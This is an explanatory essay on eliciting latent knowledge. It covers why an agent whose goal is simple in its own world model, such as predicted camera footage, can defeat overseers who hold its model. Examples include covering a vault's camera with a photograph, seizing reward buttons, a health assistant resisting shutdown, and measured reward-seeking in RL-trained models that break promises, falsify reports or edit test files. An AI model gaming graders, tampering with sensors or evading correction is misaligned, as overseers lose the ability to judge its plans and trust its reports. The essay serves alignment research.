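# Goals defined in an agent's own terms, and why its world model may not help people judge its plans

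## The argument and the ideas it uses

Some AI systems choose what to do by predicting the results of candidate plans, scoring those results, and carrying out the plan with the best score. As such systems improve, the people in charge of them may no longer be able to understand the plans. One natural remedy is to give those people everything the system has learned about the world, so that they can judge the plans for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue briefly in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that this remedy can fail.

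The paper's argument is roughly that when an AI system uses a detailed internal model of the world to pursue something easy to express in the model's own terms, such as what its cameras will show, "even humans who have that model cannot use it productively". People with a complete copy of the model could predict what the cameras will show as well as the system does. But they might be no better able to say whether a plan is safe, because safety is a human idea and the model may have no recognisable part that stands for it.

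### The vault

Christiano and colleagues build their discussion around the SmartVault, an imaginary security system. It is a building that holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room), which can work together in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

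The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People rate how good these predicted videos are, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes the one whose video gets the highest predicted rating. For simplicity, one can picture a brute-force search, though a real system would use something cleverer.

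A person can follow some of the action sequences from start to finish, but many others are far too complicated, and the owner can judge those only by the video. The video may show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is there, because a fake has replaced it, or because the vault's own actions have interfered with the camera.

In an example with invented numbers, bolting the doors gives a 97% chance that the last frame of the video shows the diamond, since a good thief sometimes gets in anyway. Fixing a photograph of the diamond over the lens gives 99.9%. A search that ranks plans by the chance that the last frame shows the diamond will choose the photograph. Christiano had made the general point in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, that corrupted sensors can show more security than anyone could achieve in reality, so a system that optimises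 for apparent security may predictably end up hacking its sensors.

### The terms

Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences and ranking them by some goal. The vault's predictor, rating model and search procedure together make up an agent, but the predictor alone is not one because it doesn't rank anything. Saying that an agent "cares about" something need only mean that the thing affects its ranking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent more abstractly, as a map that takes any change in the environment and returns a policy, meaning a rule for acting on the information available. In the paper's terms, an agent is robustly capable if it returns the best policy for every such change.

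The overseer is the person or team, perhaps with AI assistants, who must approve or reject the agent's proposed actions. In the vault example, the overseer is the owner.

An observation is any data that reaches the system through its sensors, such as camera images. Christiano and colleagues count a human inspector who visits the vault and reports on what is happening there as another kind of sensor. They worry most about the case where the vault's AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

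The world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, and what the sensors will show, after a given action. Christiano's earlier post has a compact definition with four ingredients, W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is a set of trajectories, each of which is one complete way that events could unfold.
- P assigns a probability to each trajectory. It covers both how things probably stand at the start (cars on the road, fish in the ocean) and how they change over time.
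- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is a function that gives, for each trajectory, the observation it would produce.

A person and the AI each have a world model of this kind, and the AI's is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The two models share Ω because the person and the AI are trying to account for the same videos, but they need not share anything else.

A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that no sensor reports but that the model uses to predict sensor readings. In the 2021 report, the vault's predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the values of the variables that feed into it. Three of the variables stand for the footage so far, the planned actions and the footage still to come. The rest are latent and could represent anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire.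 To make a prediction, the model fixes the earlier footage and the actions, computes probabilities for all the other variables, and outputs the later footage.

Suppose the model predicts a picture of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera. The tampering must leave some trace in the latent variables, or the model could not have predicted the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues mean this when they say that the model "knows" about the tampering. They don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking improves the model's predictions.

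Whether a variable is latent depends on whose point of view one takes. The 2021 report leaves this implicit, but Friedl and colleagues spell it out. They define the observables at a given decision as the variables the agent has immediate access to, and everything else as latent. In their example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Researchers who speak of eliciting latent knowledge mean facts that are latent for the people asking the questions.

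The AI need not have better sensors than those people. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to its operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but cannot interpret a cloud of points, while the drone's software may infer the shape and distance of every object nearby.

The last term is ontology, the set of basic concepts that a person or a model uses to describe the world. The vault's owner might think in terms of where the diamond is: inside the vault, in a robber's pack, out of the country. The predictor might instead have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. These two ontologies are fairly easy to match, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which of the owner's descriptions fits. In the notation above, matching them requires a map c from S′ to S that turns each trajectory in the AI's model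 into the corresponding trajectory in the human one. Researchers speak of an ontology mismatch when the basic concepts of the two models fail to correspond. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that developers and agent share one set of variables, so their theorems do not cover it.

### The four steps

With these terms the argument comes apart into four steps.

1. The agent's goal is simple in its own model. It ranks plans by something that it can read off the model directly, such as the predicted video.
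2. People try to get hold of that model, so that they can use the agent's knowledge without having to trust the agent.
3. The model does not contain human concepts in a form that people can use. Nothing in it is labelled "the diamond is in the room".
4. So the overseer, with the whole model to hand, still cannot tell dangerous plans from safe ones.

Here a is a candidate action sequence, u is a score given to videos, and v is a score given to states of affairs as people understand them. The agent looks for the a that maximises the expected value of u(O′(s′)), where s′ is a trajectory drawn from its model given a. The overseer wants to know the expected value of v(c(s′)). A copy of the agent's model supplies S′, P′ and O′, which are enough to compute the first quantity once u is given. The second quantity also requires c, which is not part of the model because the agent never needed it.

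The argument begins with the agent's goal because the goal affects whether the agent needs an internal quantity that tracks the diamond. If the agent ranked plans by whether the diamond was actually in the room, it would need such a quantity, and people might be able to find it and use it to judge plans themselves. An agent that ranks plans by what it predicts the video will show doesn't need to single out any such quantity, even though what happens to the diamond constantly affects its predictions.

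Christiano gave a starker version in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. Suppose a model describes the world as atoms bouncing around. A search can use this model to find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room. It can't look for the action that leaves the people in the room happy, because that goal has no meaning in the model's own terms. The model may still predict, frame by frame, footage of people who talk about being happy. But that is a prediction about observations, and a plan that tampered with the camera would also produce footage of smiling people.

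The word "cannot" in the argument refers to a worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, looks for methods that work even in the worst case, and its researchers drop a method once they can describe a single plausible situation in which it fails. The Bayes net is part of one such situation. The authors expect real systems to reason in messier ways, and they do not claim that every world model will be useless to the people who receive it. They also think that a correct translation, the map c, ought to exist, and that people might recognise it at once if they found it.

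The examples also use mundane questions that an overseer can ask without defining happiness, such as whether a diamond is on a pedestal or whether a camera shows what is in front of it. If people cannot get even these answers from the model, they cannot get answers to harder questions either.

### Where the argument comes from

The whole argument takes up one sentence in the 2021 report, at the end of a passage about how two problems relate. The larger problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is how to train a model to report what it knows. The smaller one, ontology identification, is the special case where the model works by probabilistic inference over variables that correspond in some way to the variables in people's heads, and the hard part is finding the correspondence. ARC described the core difficulty of the report as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC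 credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, with being interested in ontology identification long before it was.

The sentence describes how Christiano's own thinking developed. He had started from a more alarming possibility, that gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts a network's parameters bit by bit to reduce its errors) would produce "a competent consequentialist". Such an agent is good at choosing actions for their effects, and may prefer effects that nobody intended. If training tends to produce such agents, one response is to learn only what the agent knows, without creating the agent itself.

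In the interview with Filan, he described the hope in more detail. Training may produce a system whose useful knowledge comes with an unwelcome intention, and he would like to discard the intention and use the knowledge to help people get what they want. He gave an example where this looks feasible, though he warned that no real neural network would be so tidy. In the example, a system stores facts in a language people can read and applies rules to derive new ones. Its last step is to look for an action that, according to the facts it has derived, leads to someone pressing its reward button. People could remove that step and use the derived facts to answer questions.

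That example depends largely on the phrase "in a language people can read". Christiano looked for cases where knowledge and intention would be hard to separate, and he was spending most of his time on the case of a model whose facts are expressed in some other set of concepts. Imitative generalization, a proposal to search for knowledge that lets people make good predictions themselves, faced the same obstacle. The authors were unsure whether this obstacle accounted for 50% or 5% of the difficulty that remained in the larger problem.

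### What "resisting oversight" means here

The vault's search procedure compares scores, and covering the lens with a photograph scores higher than bolting the doors. The agent need not be struggling against oversight, and fooling the owner is not part of its goal. The owner can inspect every number in the agent's world model, including those that encode the photograph. The check fails because the owner has no way to identify those numbers and read them as "something is covering the lens".

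An agent might also try to hide things. Christiano came to the problem by worrying about such an agent, and in the interview he imagined an AI that puts up a nice little village in front of the camera and makes sure the camera never turns away from it. The argument applies to that AI, but it applies equally to one with no inclination to deceive anybody.

The owner lacks a truthful answer to a simple question. Christiano and colleagues point out that a truthful "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be reason enough to reject a plan. The owner would not have to understand how the tampering worked or what goes on inside the predictor.

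## Goals that are simple in the agent's own model

The argument's first step concerns how the agent ranks plans. The vault's rule, in shorter notation, is to choose the action a that maximises

E[ f(o) | a ]

where o is the predicted observation and f is the score written earlier as u, with the added condition that it be simple. "Simple" means roughly that a programmer who had the model could write f in a few lines. "How closely does the last frame match this picture?" would qualify, and so would "What do the numbers on the reward channel add up to?" Goals of this kind are observation-defined.

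A goal about the world needs a further function. The agent would have to maximise E[ g(s′) | a ], where s′ is a trajectory in its model and g returns 1 if the diamond is still in the room and 0 if it isn't. Because g takes latent variables as its input, a programmer can write it only after working out which of those variables relate to diamonds. This may take an afternoon if the model keeps one variable for each point in space, but it may be the hardest part of the project if gradient descent built the model from raw video.

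Christiano's model of bouncing atoms, from the interview with Filan, shows that the problem also affects goals that aren't about what a camera records. Leaving the fewest atoms in a room is a simple goal in that model, whereas making the people there happy is not. No sensor measures the number of atoms, so it is a latent variable, and the goal is simple in the model without being observation-defined.

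The two kinds of simple goal go wrong in different ways. An agent that minimises the number of atoms in a room has no particular reason to cover the camera, because doing so leaves just as many atoms in the room. It would rather pump out the air. An agent that ranks plans by predicted footage does have a strong reason to interfere with the camera. The discussion below focuses mostly on goals defined by observations, partly because every agent has observations and partly because a training signal usually reaches the agent as an observation.

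### A robot that plans this way

Robots already plan by a rule of this kind. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a video model on more than a million hours of internet footage. Its encoder turns images into long lists of numbers, or points in a "latent space". The team then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm footage and records of the arms' movements, to predict the encoding of the next camera image after a given movement.

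To set the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the result. The planner encodes the photograph as z* and looks for the movement a that minimises

‖ P(z, a) − z* ‖₁

Here z is the encoding of the current camera image, P is the predictor, and the bars are the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The planner samples many movements, keeps the best, samples again near those, and repeats. It then executes the best movement it found and starts over with a new image. The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training footage. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these longer tasks, people also had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages.

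The planner only has to reduce a distance. Nobody specified what a cup is for the planner, and no part of its calculation has to determine whether the cup is where it should be. So a system can act competently on a goal that consists entirely of its own internal numbers, which the first step of the argument requires.

The robot is otherwise a tame example, because a person picks the goal and can look at the photograph, and the planner plans only a moment ahead. Holding a good enough print of the photograph up to the lens would bring the distance close to zero, but the robot has no print and doesn't plan far enough ahead to go and find one.

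### Why the available goals tend to be the wrong ones

No photograph exists of a future that has gone well, which helps illustrate an asymmetry that Christiano described in 2020. This asymmetry explains why he expected the difficulty to favour dangerous systems over helpful ones.

He divided what a model knows into accessible and inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learned from checkable things would also report it correctly with no further work. For example, what Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and listen, but what she is thinking is not. A model that predicts her speech well probably tracks her thoughts in some form, since they explain what she says, but turning that internal record into an understandable report takes extra machinery that predicting her speech doesn't require.

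A planner meant to bring about human flourishing needs access to one particular quantity, namely how good a given plan is for people. A dangerous planner's requirement is much easier to meet, because it can pursue any long-term quantity that more influence over the world helps to increase.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty quantities in a model could serve as long-term goals, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being available to a planner. Flourishing is only one of these quantities, so its chance is 5%, but the chance that at least one of the fifty is available is about 92%. The independence assumption is doubtful, and an available goal can harm people only if a system pursues it, either because someone built the system to do so or because training produced it by accident.

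People might respond by aiming at things they can measure. They could ask which plan leaves them richer, safer and better placed next year, rather than which leads to a good century, and work out the rest later. Christiano thought such measurable stand-ins would leave too much out. He compared the result to a company that runs entirely on A/B tests of easily checked metrics. It would sacrifice whatever it couldn't measure, such as the maintainability of its code and the goodwill of its customers, and would soon lose to competitors that considered everything that mattered. Even whether people are better placed next year depends on judgments that are hard to check, such as whether someone is manipulating them.

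The comparison seems fair but incomplete. Companies do run on crude metrics and often do well, but they also have managers who notice when a metric has stopped making sense. Christiano worries about decisions where nobody can notice this.

### Influence and sensor tampering

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a smaller example in which somebody wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image and a reward signal, which a human observer sends by pressing a button on seeing an apricot. This works for a weak agent, because it can only get the reward by providing an apricot. A more capable agent could fool the observer with fakes that are easy to make, or seize the button. It could also change what it receives when somebody presses the button, or take over the reward channel.

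Arbital gives a toy version of this problem. Variables E₁, …, Eₙ describe the environment, with E₁ standing for an apricot on the plate, and R is the reward. In early training the designers restrict the agent's actions, for instance by clipping every number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range only the first m variables ever change, the others stay at zero, and R equals E₁ exactly. When the designers later widen the range, the agent can affect the remaining variables too, and some settings of these produce reward without an apricot and are easier to bring about than an apricot on the plate.

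Everything in the early phase fits "pursue E₁" and "pursue R" equally well. The Arbital article predicts that ordinary training would produce an agent that makes apricots at first and switches to easier methods once it can. Designers could add a signal Q that reports tampering with R, but a sufficiently capable agent will eventually be able to tamper with Q too. Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that training an agent to avoid tampering might teach it only to avoid its own tampering. If a stranger started interfering with the reward button, Yudkowsky would have more hope for an agent whose goal really was the apricot.

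Ring and Orseau formalised the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are idealised planners that weigh every hypothesis about the environment that a computer program could express. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", a program of its own choosing that rewrites its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that maximises reward will use the box to give itself the highest reward forever. An agent pursuing a goal that it recognises by its observations will also use the box, as will an agent that aims to predict its inputs, since the box can make them trivially predictable. But an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has reason to leave the box alone, because the box's output would teach it nothing.

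In that setting the agent doesn't have to look for the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, ask how an agent might come to look for one. They imagine a screen that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: that reward is the number on the screen, and that reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a slip of paper with a 1 on it between the screen and the camera. The test takes little effort, and if the camera hypothesis is right, the paper yields more reward than any improvement to the world.

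The paper also connects tampering with influence. Once the slip of paper is in place, a person might still take it away, or the camera might break. More energy and more control over the surroundings would always reduce that chance a little further, so the agent has a lasting use for resources that people need. The argument rests on stated assumptions that a reader can reject, including that the agent has no strong built-in leaning towards the screen hypothesis and that it loses little by running the experiment.

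An agent with an observation-defined goal can be dangerous without faking anything. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about which motives training selects for, imagines a health assistant whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The assistant might set its own reward signal to infinity and build a fortress around its processors, or it might leave the signal alone and force the user into endless cardio training on pain of death. In both cases it has reason to stop people from switching it off, but only in the first has it tampered with the signal. Which it did would depend on whether its plans treat the reward process as something it can change.

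### Whether reward becomes the goal

The agents discussed so far have goals because somebody wrote down f and attached a search to it. Large language models mostly aren't made that way. Developers train them by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's attempts and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way isn't necessarily trying to get a high score.

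Alex Turner objected to this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that this computation need not refer to reward. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned, roughly, to run its grabbing routine if its trash detector fires near the centre of its visual field. Training reinforced this pattern because it earned reward, but the pattern itself is about trash. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, a model could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment.

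Turner's objection also applies to models that exploit flaws in their scoring. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means taking unintended actions that score well, from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would score well and acting on it. A game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles was reward-hacking, though it had no concept of a reward model. A model that considers faking its test results, reasons that the grader would probably catch it, and writes honest code is reward-seeking, even though its behaviour looks perfectly good.

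This seems right about what training guarantees, but it leaves open what training tends to produce in a model that was trained on text about graders and can often detect when it is being graded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might tend to produce reward-seeking because a single goal that applies in every context is reinforced in more circumstances than a habit that helps in only one.

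*Physics of RL* puts this into a toy model. Each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or some local skill. The approach that scores better becomes more common, and the agent improves at each approach with use. Part of what it learns in one environment carries over to others. If reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do, then adding enough environments makes it dominate, even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was at first, the more environments this takes, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

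The post's author warns against taking the details seriously. In the toy model, for example, getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help the reward-reasoning approach at all, an assumption that is probably false. A reader pointed out that arithmetic generalises well across environments and isn't reward-seeking, so the argument favours many kinds of general skill.

### Measuring reward-seeking

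When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval will behave the same way as a model that does what its developers intend. To tell these models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what the model believed about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fake documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In these the grader prefers one coding habit, say double quotes, while another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and computed

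gap = (rate of the habit when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't) − (rate of the habit when the other party likes it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other party could be users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU regulation used as a control.

The documents had to set two parties against each other. In preliminary trials they described only one, and the team couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. One model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain way of writing lists, concluded that leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote its lists that way.

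The researchers checked the improved method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other evaluations, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but the validation was still imperfect.

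They then applied the method to four snapshots from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the lean towards the grader grew from the early to the late snapshots, while preferences among the other parties changed less. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

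A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by using it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
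|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before reading any documents. Reading that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

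Some of the model's written reasoning shows this plainly. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a late snapshot of the model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Training that produces cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to edit the test files. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original.

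There is also evidence from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes an experiment in which researchers steered the model against its internal representation of its grader. The model's behaviour shifted and its training reward fell, neither of which should have happened if the representation had no effect on what the model did.

The o3 result comes from one training run on mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after its RL training, and did not find the effect. This null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked. They warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model wasn't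 seeking reward or that the recipe didn't suit it. Olmo's training may also differ from o3's in some way that matters. For now, the claim that RL produces reward-seeking rests mainly on o3, and there is little evidence that it does so in general.

Other researchers are trying to predict when RL amplifies a behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. Let L be the log-odds that a model shows some behaviour, and let g be how much higher the behaviour's rewards are than those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. In the simplest such equation, each batch of training raises L by a constant times g. If a behaviour starts in one attempt out of a thousand (L ≈ −7) and L rises by 0.01 per batch, the behaviour would reach half of all attempts after about 700 batches. Beam's developers fitted the constant to a single run. With that constant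 and measurements from before RL began, they could predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

Teun van der Weij and six co-authors pursue the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to use measurements to test arguments about training that are still mostly qualitative, and they hope that identifying the pressures that produce misaligned traits will let developers address those pressures directly.

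The reward-seeking experiments test only part of the argument's first step. A model that breaks a promise because the grader will approve has a goal something like the button press instead of the apricot. But people share the concept of "what the grader rewards", and the researchers could shift the model's beliefs about it with documents in plain English. None of the goals in these experiments would be hard for people even to state. Højmark and colleagues take their results as some evidence that the model's idea of a grader matches the human one. They add that much more RL could reshape a model's concepts into ones that plain-English documents can't express.

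## Giving people the agent's knowledge

Christiano's hope of keeping an agent's knowledge and discarding its goal looks most feasible for a system whose facts are in readable language. He told Filan that people would train such a system to report its conclusions, and would check them one deduction at a time. Someone who has seen the facts at step n − 1 can judge a proposed fact at step n much more easily than someone who starts from nothing. People would then use the checked conclusions to judge how good each candidate action was. Christiano wanted to use these judgments as a reward signal to train an AI, because people carrying out written instructions would be too slow to compete with an AI that acts for itself.

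Checking deductions doesn't help with facts that nobody can deduce. The height of the Eiffel Tower, to use Christiano's example, can't be worked out by answering simpler questions. Somebody has to look it up, and gradient descent stores many facts like this in a network's weights. It would take people far too long to go back through all the training data themselves. They could train the network to answer questions, but only questions whose answers they can check. On other questions, it may learn to give whatever answer a person would have given.

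Imitative generalization is Christiano's attempt to get round this. He first described it in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). The method searches from the start for knowledge that people can use, rather than extracting knowledge from a finished agent.

### Scoring a body of knowledge

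In Barnes's example, people must sort photographs of dogs by breed without knowing the breeds. They have a set of labelled photographs, D, and a set of unlabelled ones, D′. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, but some of the huskies in D′ are on grass. A network trained on D may learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. This rule works perfectly on D but fails on the huskies in D′ that are on grass. Even a person who had never seen a husky would find the rule absurd, and the method tries to use that reaction.

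It looks for the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

- z is a candidate body of knowledge. Here it is a text that explains how to recognise each breed.
- P_H(z) is the probability that people give to z before they see any of the labelled data. The H stands for "human".
- xᵢ is the i-th photograph in D, and yᵢ is its correct label.
- P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people give to the correct label when they look at the photograph and assume that z is true.

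The sum covers every example in D. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) shows, the formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent, the probability of z given all the data is proportional to P_H(z) multiplied by the probability of each label given z, and taking logarithms turns this product into the sum above. So z* is the candidate that people would consider most probable if they could study all of D and update on it correctly.

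Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 breeds and that D contains 100 photographs of huskies. The scores, in natural logarithms, might look like this:

| Candidate z | Plausibility | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big fluffy dogs that resemble wolves | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| A picture with a white lower half shows a husky | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |
| No instructions at all | 0 | −460.5 | −460.5 |
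| A bare list of the 100 correct labels | −460.5 | 0 | −460.5 |

The first two candidates predict the labels equally well, since each leads people to give the right label a probability of 0.95, so the more plausible one scores higher. With no instructions, people can only guess, with a one in a hundred chance of being right on each photograph. The list of labels fits perfectly but scores no better than giving no instructions, because people had no prior reason to expect those particular labels, and each one lowers plausibility as much as it improves fit. A fact improves the score only if it helps with many examples.

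People can't judge millions of candidates by hand, so the full procedure trains models to stand in for them:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates are, and how well various labels fit a photograph if a given candidate is true. In practice they compare pairs, because hardly anyone can state such probabilities outright.
2. One model learns to predict the plausibility judgments, and another learns to predict the judgments about labels.
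3. A search uses both models to look for z*. As it reaches new kinds of candidate, people judge some of those too and the models train on the results.
4. People read z* and use it to label a random sample of D′.
5. A final model learns to imitate these labels and then labels the rest of D′.

In this procedure, people generalize from snow to grass. The final model only has to imitate them on photographs from the same collection as its training photographs, which neural networks do fairly reliably.

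In imitative generalization, z gets a good score only if people who rely on it predict well. A simpler scheme would train a network to make predictions and explain them, penalizing explanations that sound suspicious, but the explanations would not have to match the reasoning behind the predictions.

Barnes concedes that people don't need this method to classify dogs, since they could buy a guide to the breeds or study D and take notes. The method is meant for cases where no guide exists and the data are too extensive or intricate for people to learn from directly.

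Knowledge is also not fully separated from goals, because the last step trains a new network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes an objection from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, that this network might pursue power and imitate people only as a means to it. Testing on random samples shows that a network behaves well on average, but as Christiano told Filan, a system could still do something catastrophic in one decision out of a quadrillion.

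### A reference manual found by gradient descent

For something more ambitious than dog breeds, Christiano described z to Filan as a big reference manual. A large team of people would use the manual to do whatever a network would have been trained to do, such as predict the next word of a web page. They would trust every entry as if someone benevolent had written it to help them. Gradient descent would adjust the manual, instead of a network's weights, until the team predicted well.

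One entry might give the height of the Eiffel Tower. Others might describe how thieves behave or how a camera fails, and people could use those to judge the vault's plans. The manual contains no ranking of plans, so its users have to rank the plans themselves.

Christiano hoped that such a manual would be smaller than a scheming AI with the same knowledge, because the AI also has to contain a goal and some machinery for pursuing it. If gradient descent finds small solutions more easily than large ones, it might find the manual first.

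The hope depends on r, the number of extra parameters needed to put the agent's knowledge into a form that people can use. Let k be the number needed to store the knowledge in whatever form suits the agent, and g the number needed for the goal and the planning machinery. The agent takes up k + g parameters and the manual k + r, so the manual is smaller only if r is less than g. A goal that is simple in the agent's own model adds very little to g. If the knowledge takes up a billion parameters and the goal and planning machinery ten million, the manual is smaller only if making the knowledge usable adds less than 1% to its size.

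Christiano told Filan that it was very unclear whether this could be done. He thought the method would probably also require more ordinary safety measures, such as searching for inputs that make a system misbehave.

### Systems that plan with an inner model

An appendix to the 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu applies the idea to a planner hidden inside what looks like only a predictor. Suppose the vault's predictor contains a smaller model of the world and has the equivalent of pen and paper. It uses the smaller model to choose the calculations it expects to lead to an accurate prediction, then does them on the paper.

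This predictor is itself an agent, with low prediction error as its goal. If it is clever enough, it may recognise that some inputs could never have appeared in training. It has no reason to predict well on those inputs, because they cannot affect its score.

The appendix proposes learning the inner model directly, in a form people can use. The whole predictor has to contain both the inner model and the machinery that plans with it, so the inner model alone should be simpler and easier to find. People would take over the planning, with AI assistants helping them decide which calculations to do. If they used the inner model as effectively as the predictor did, the search for z* should settle on the inner model. A final system would then learn to imitate these people, and gradient descent would not have to find the original planner.

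Both conditions are demanding. People have to be as good at using the inner model as the machinery they replace, and the inner model has to exist in a form they can use. Even then, they would have to extract the inner model's information about the diamond, so they would face the original problem again in a smaller system.

While it runs, a predictor might also train a fast special-purpose network to simulate the objects in the room, and this network would have knowledge that the inner model lacks. The appendix suggests that people could learn to identify this inner training process and question the resulting network separately. But it says that a realistic system would probably contain a messy collection of such models. It calls these ideas preliminary and says it was very unclear how hard the problem would turn out to be.

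### Difficulties that arise even when concepts match

Suppose the best manual describes the world entirely in concepts that people already have. (If it doesn't, people will find it much harder to understand.) Christiano told Filan that a neural network can still store far more than people can write down, and that "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text".

A network with a billion parameters is small by current standards, but printing them all would take two million pages, at five characters per parameter and 2,500 characters per page. One person reading without sleep, at two minutes a page, would need more than seven years to finish. AI assistants might find the few pages that matter for a given question, though somebody would still have to produce all two million. Christiano had hoped that amplification or debate, two ways of using AI to help people reason, would make such a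 search possible.

Skills are especially hard to write down. Christiano gives the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate a certain kind of curve with books. People can describe that curve in words, but the description takes up far more space than the weights did, which makes it harder to search for. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling photographs using only written instructions, which would have to explain how to go through the image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. Sighted people can look at a diagram of a husky, but it is much less clear what would help anyone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

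Text is also hard to optimise. Gradient descent works because a tiny change to a weight produces a tiny change in the error, but words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Barnes suggests that people could propose descriptions of the breeds, and a model could learn to imitate their proposals and guide the search.

Her alternative is to let z be a neural network with written annotations, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". The blind labeller could then run the network and see that it has detected pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat, without knowing how. The search could start from a network already trained on D, and the text could be much shorter.

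But the annotations could be wrong. If the search labels a snow detector as a husky detector, people will predict the labels in D just as well, because all the huskies there are on snow. Barnes relies on the plausibility term to rule this out. A person who sees the supposed husky detector fire because of a white background, and not ears or a tail, should find the annotation implausible. This would probably work for dogs and snow, but Barnes says it isn't clear what annotations would let people use all the knowledge in a large network, or even judge whether its calculations are plausible.

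### Putting a probability on a whole library

The plausibility term has a separate problem in every format. Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), doubted that people could assign a probability to z as a whole, even if they could assign one to each statement in it.

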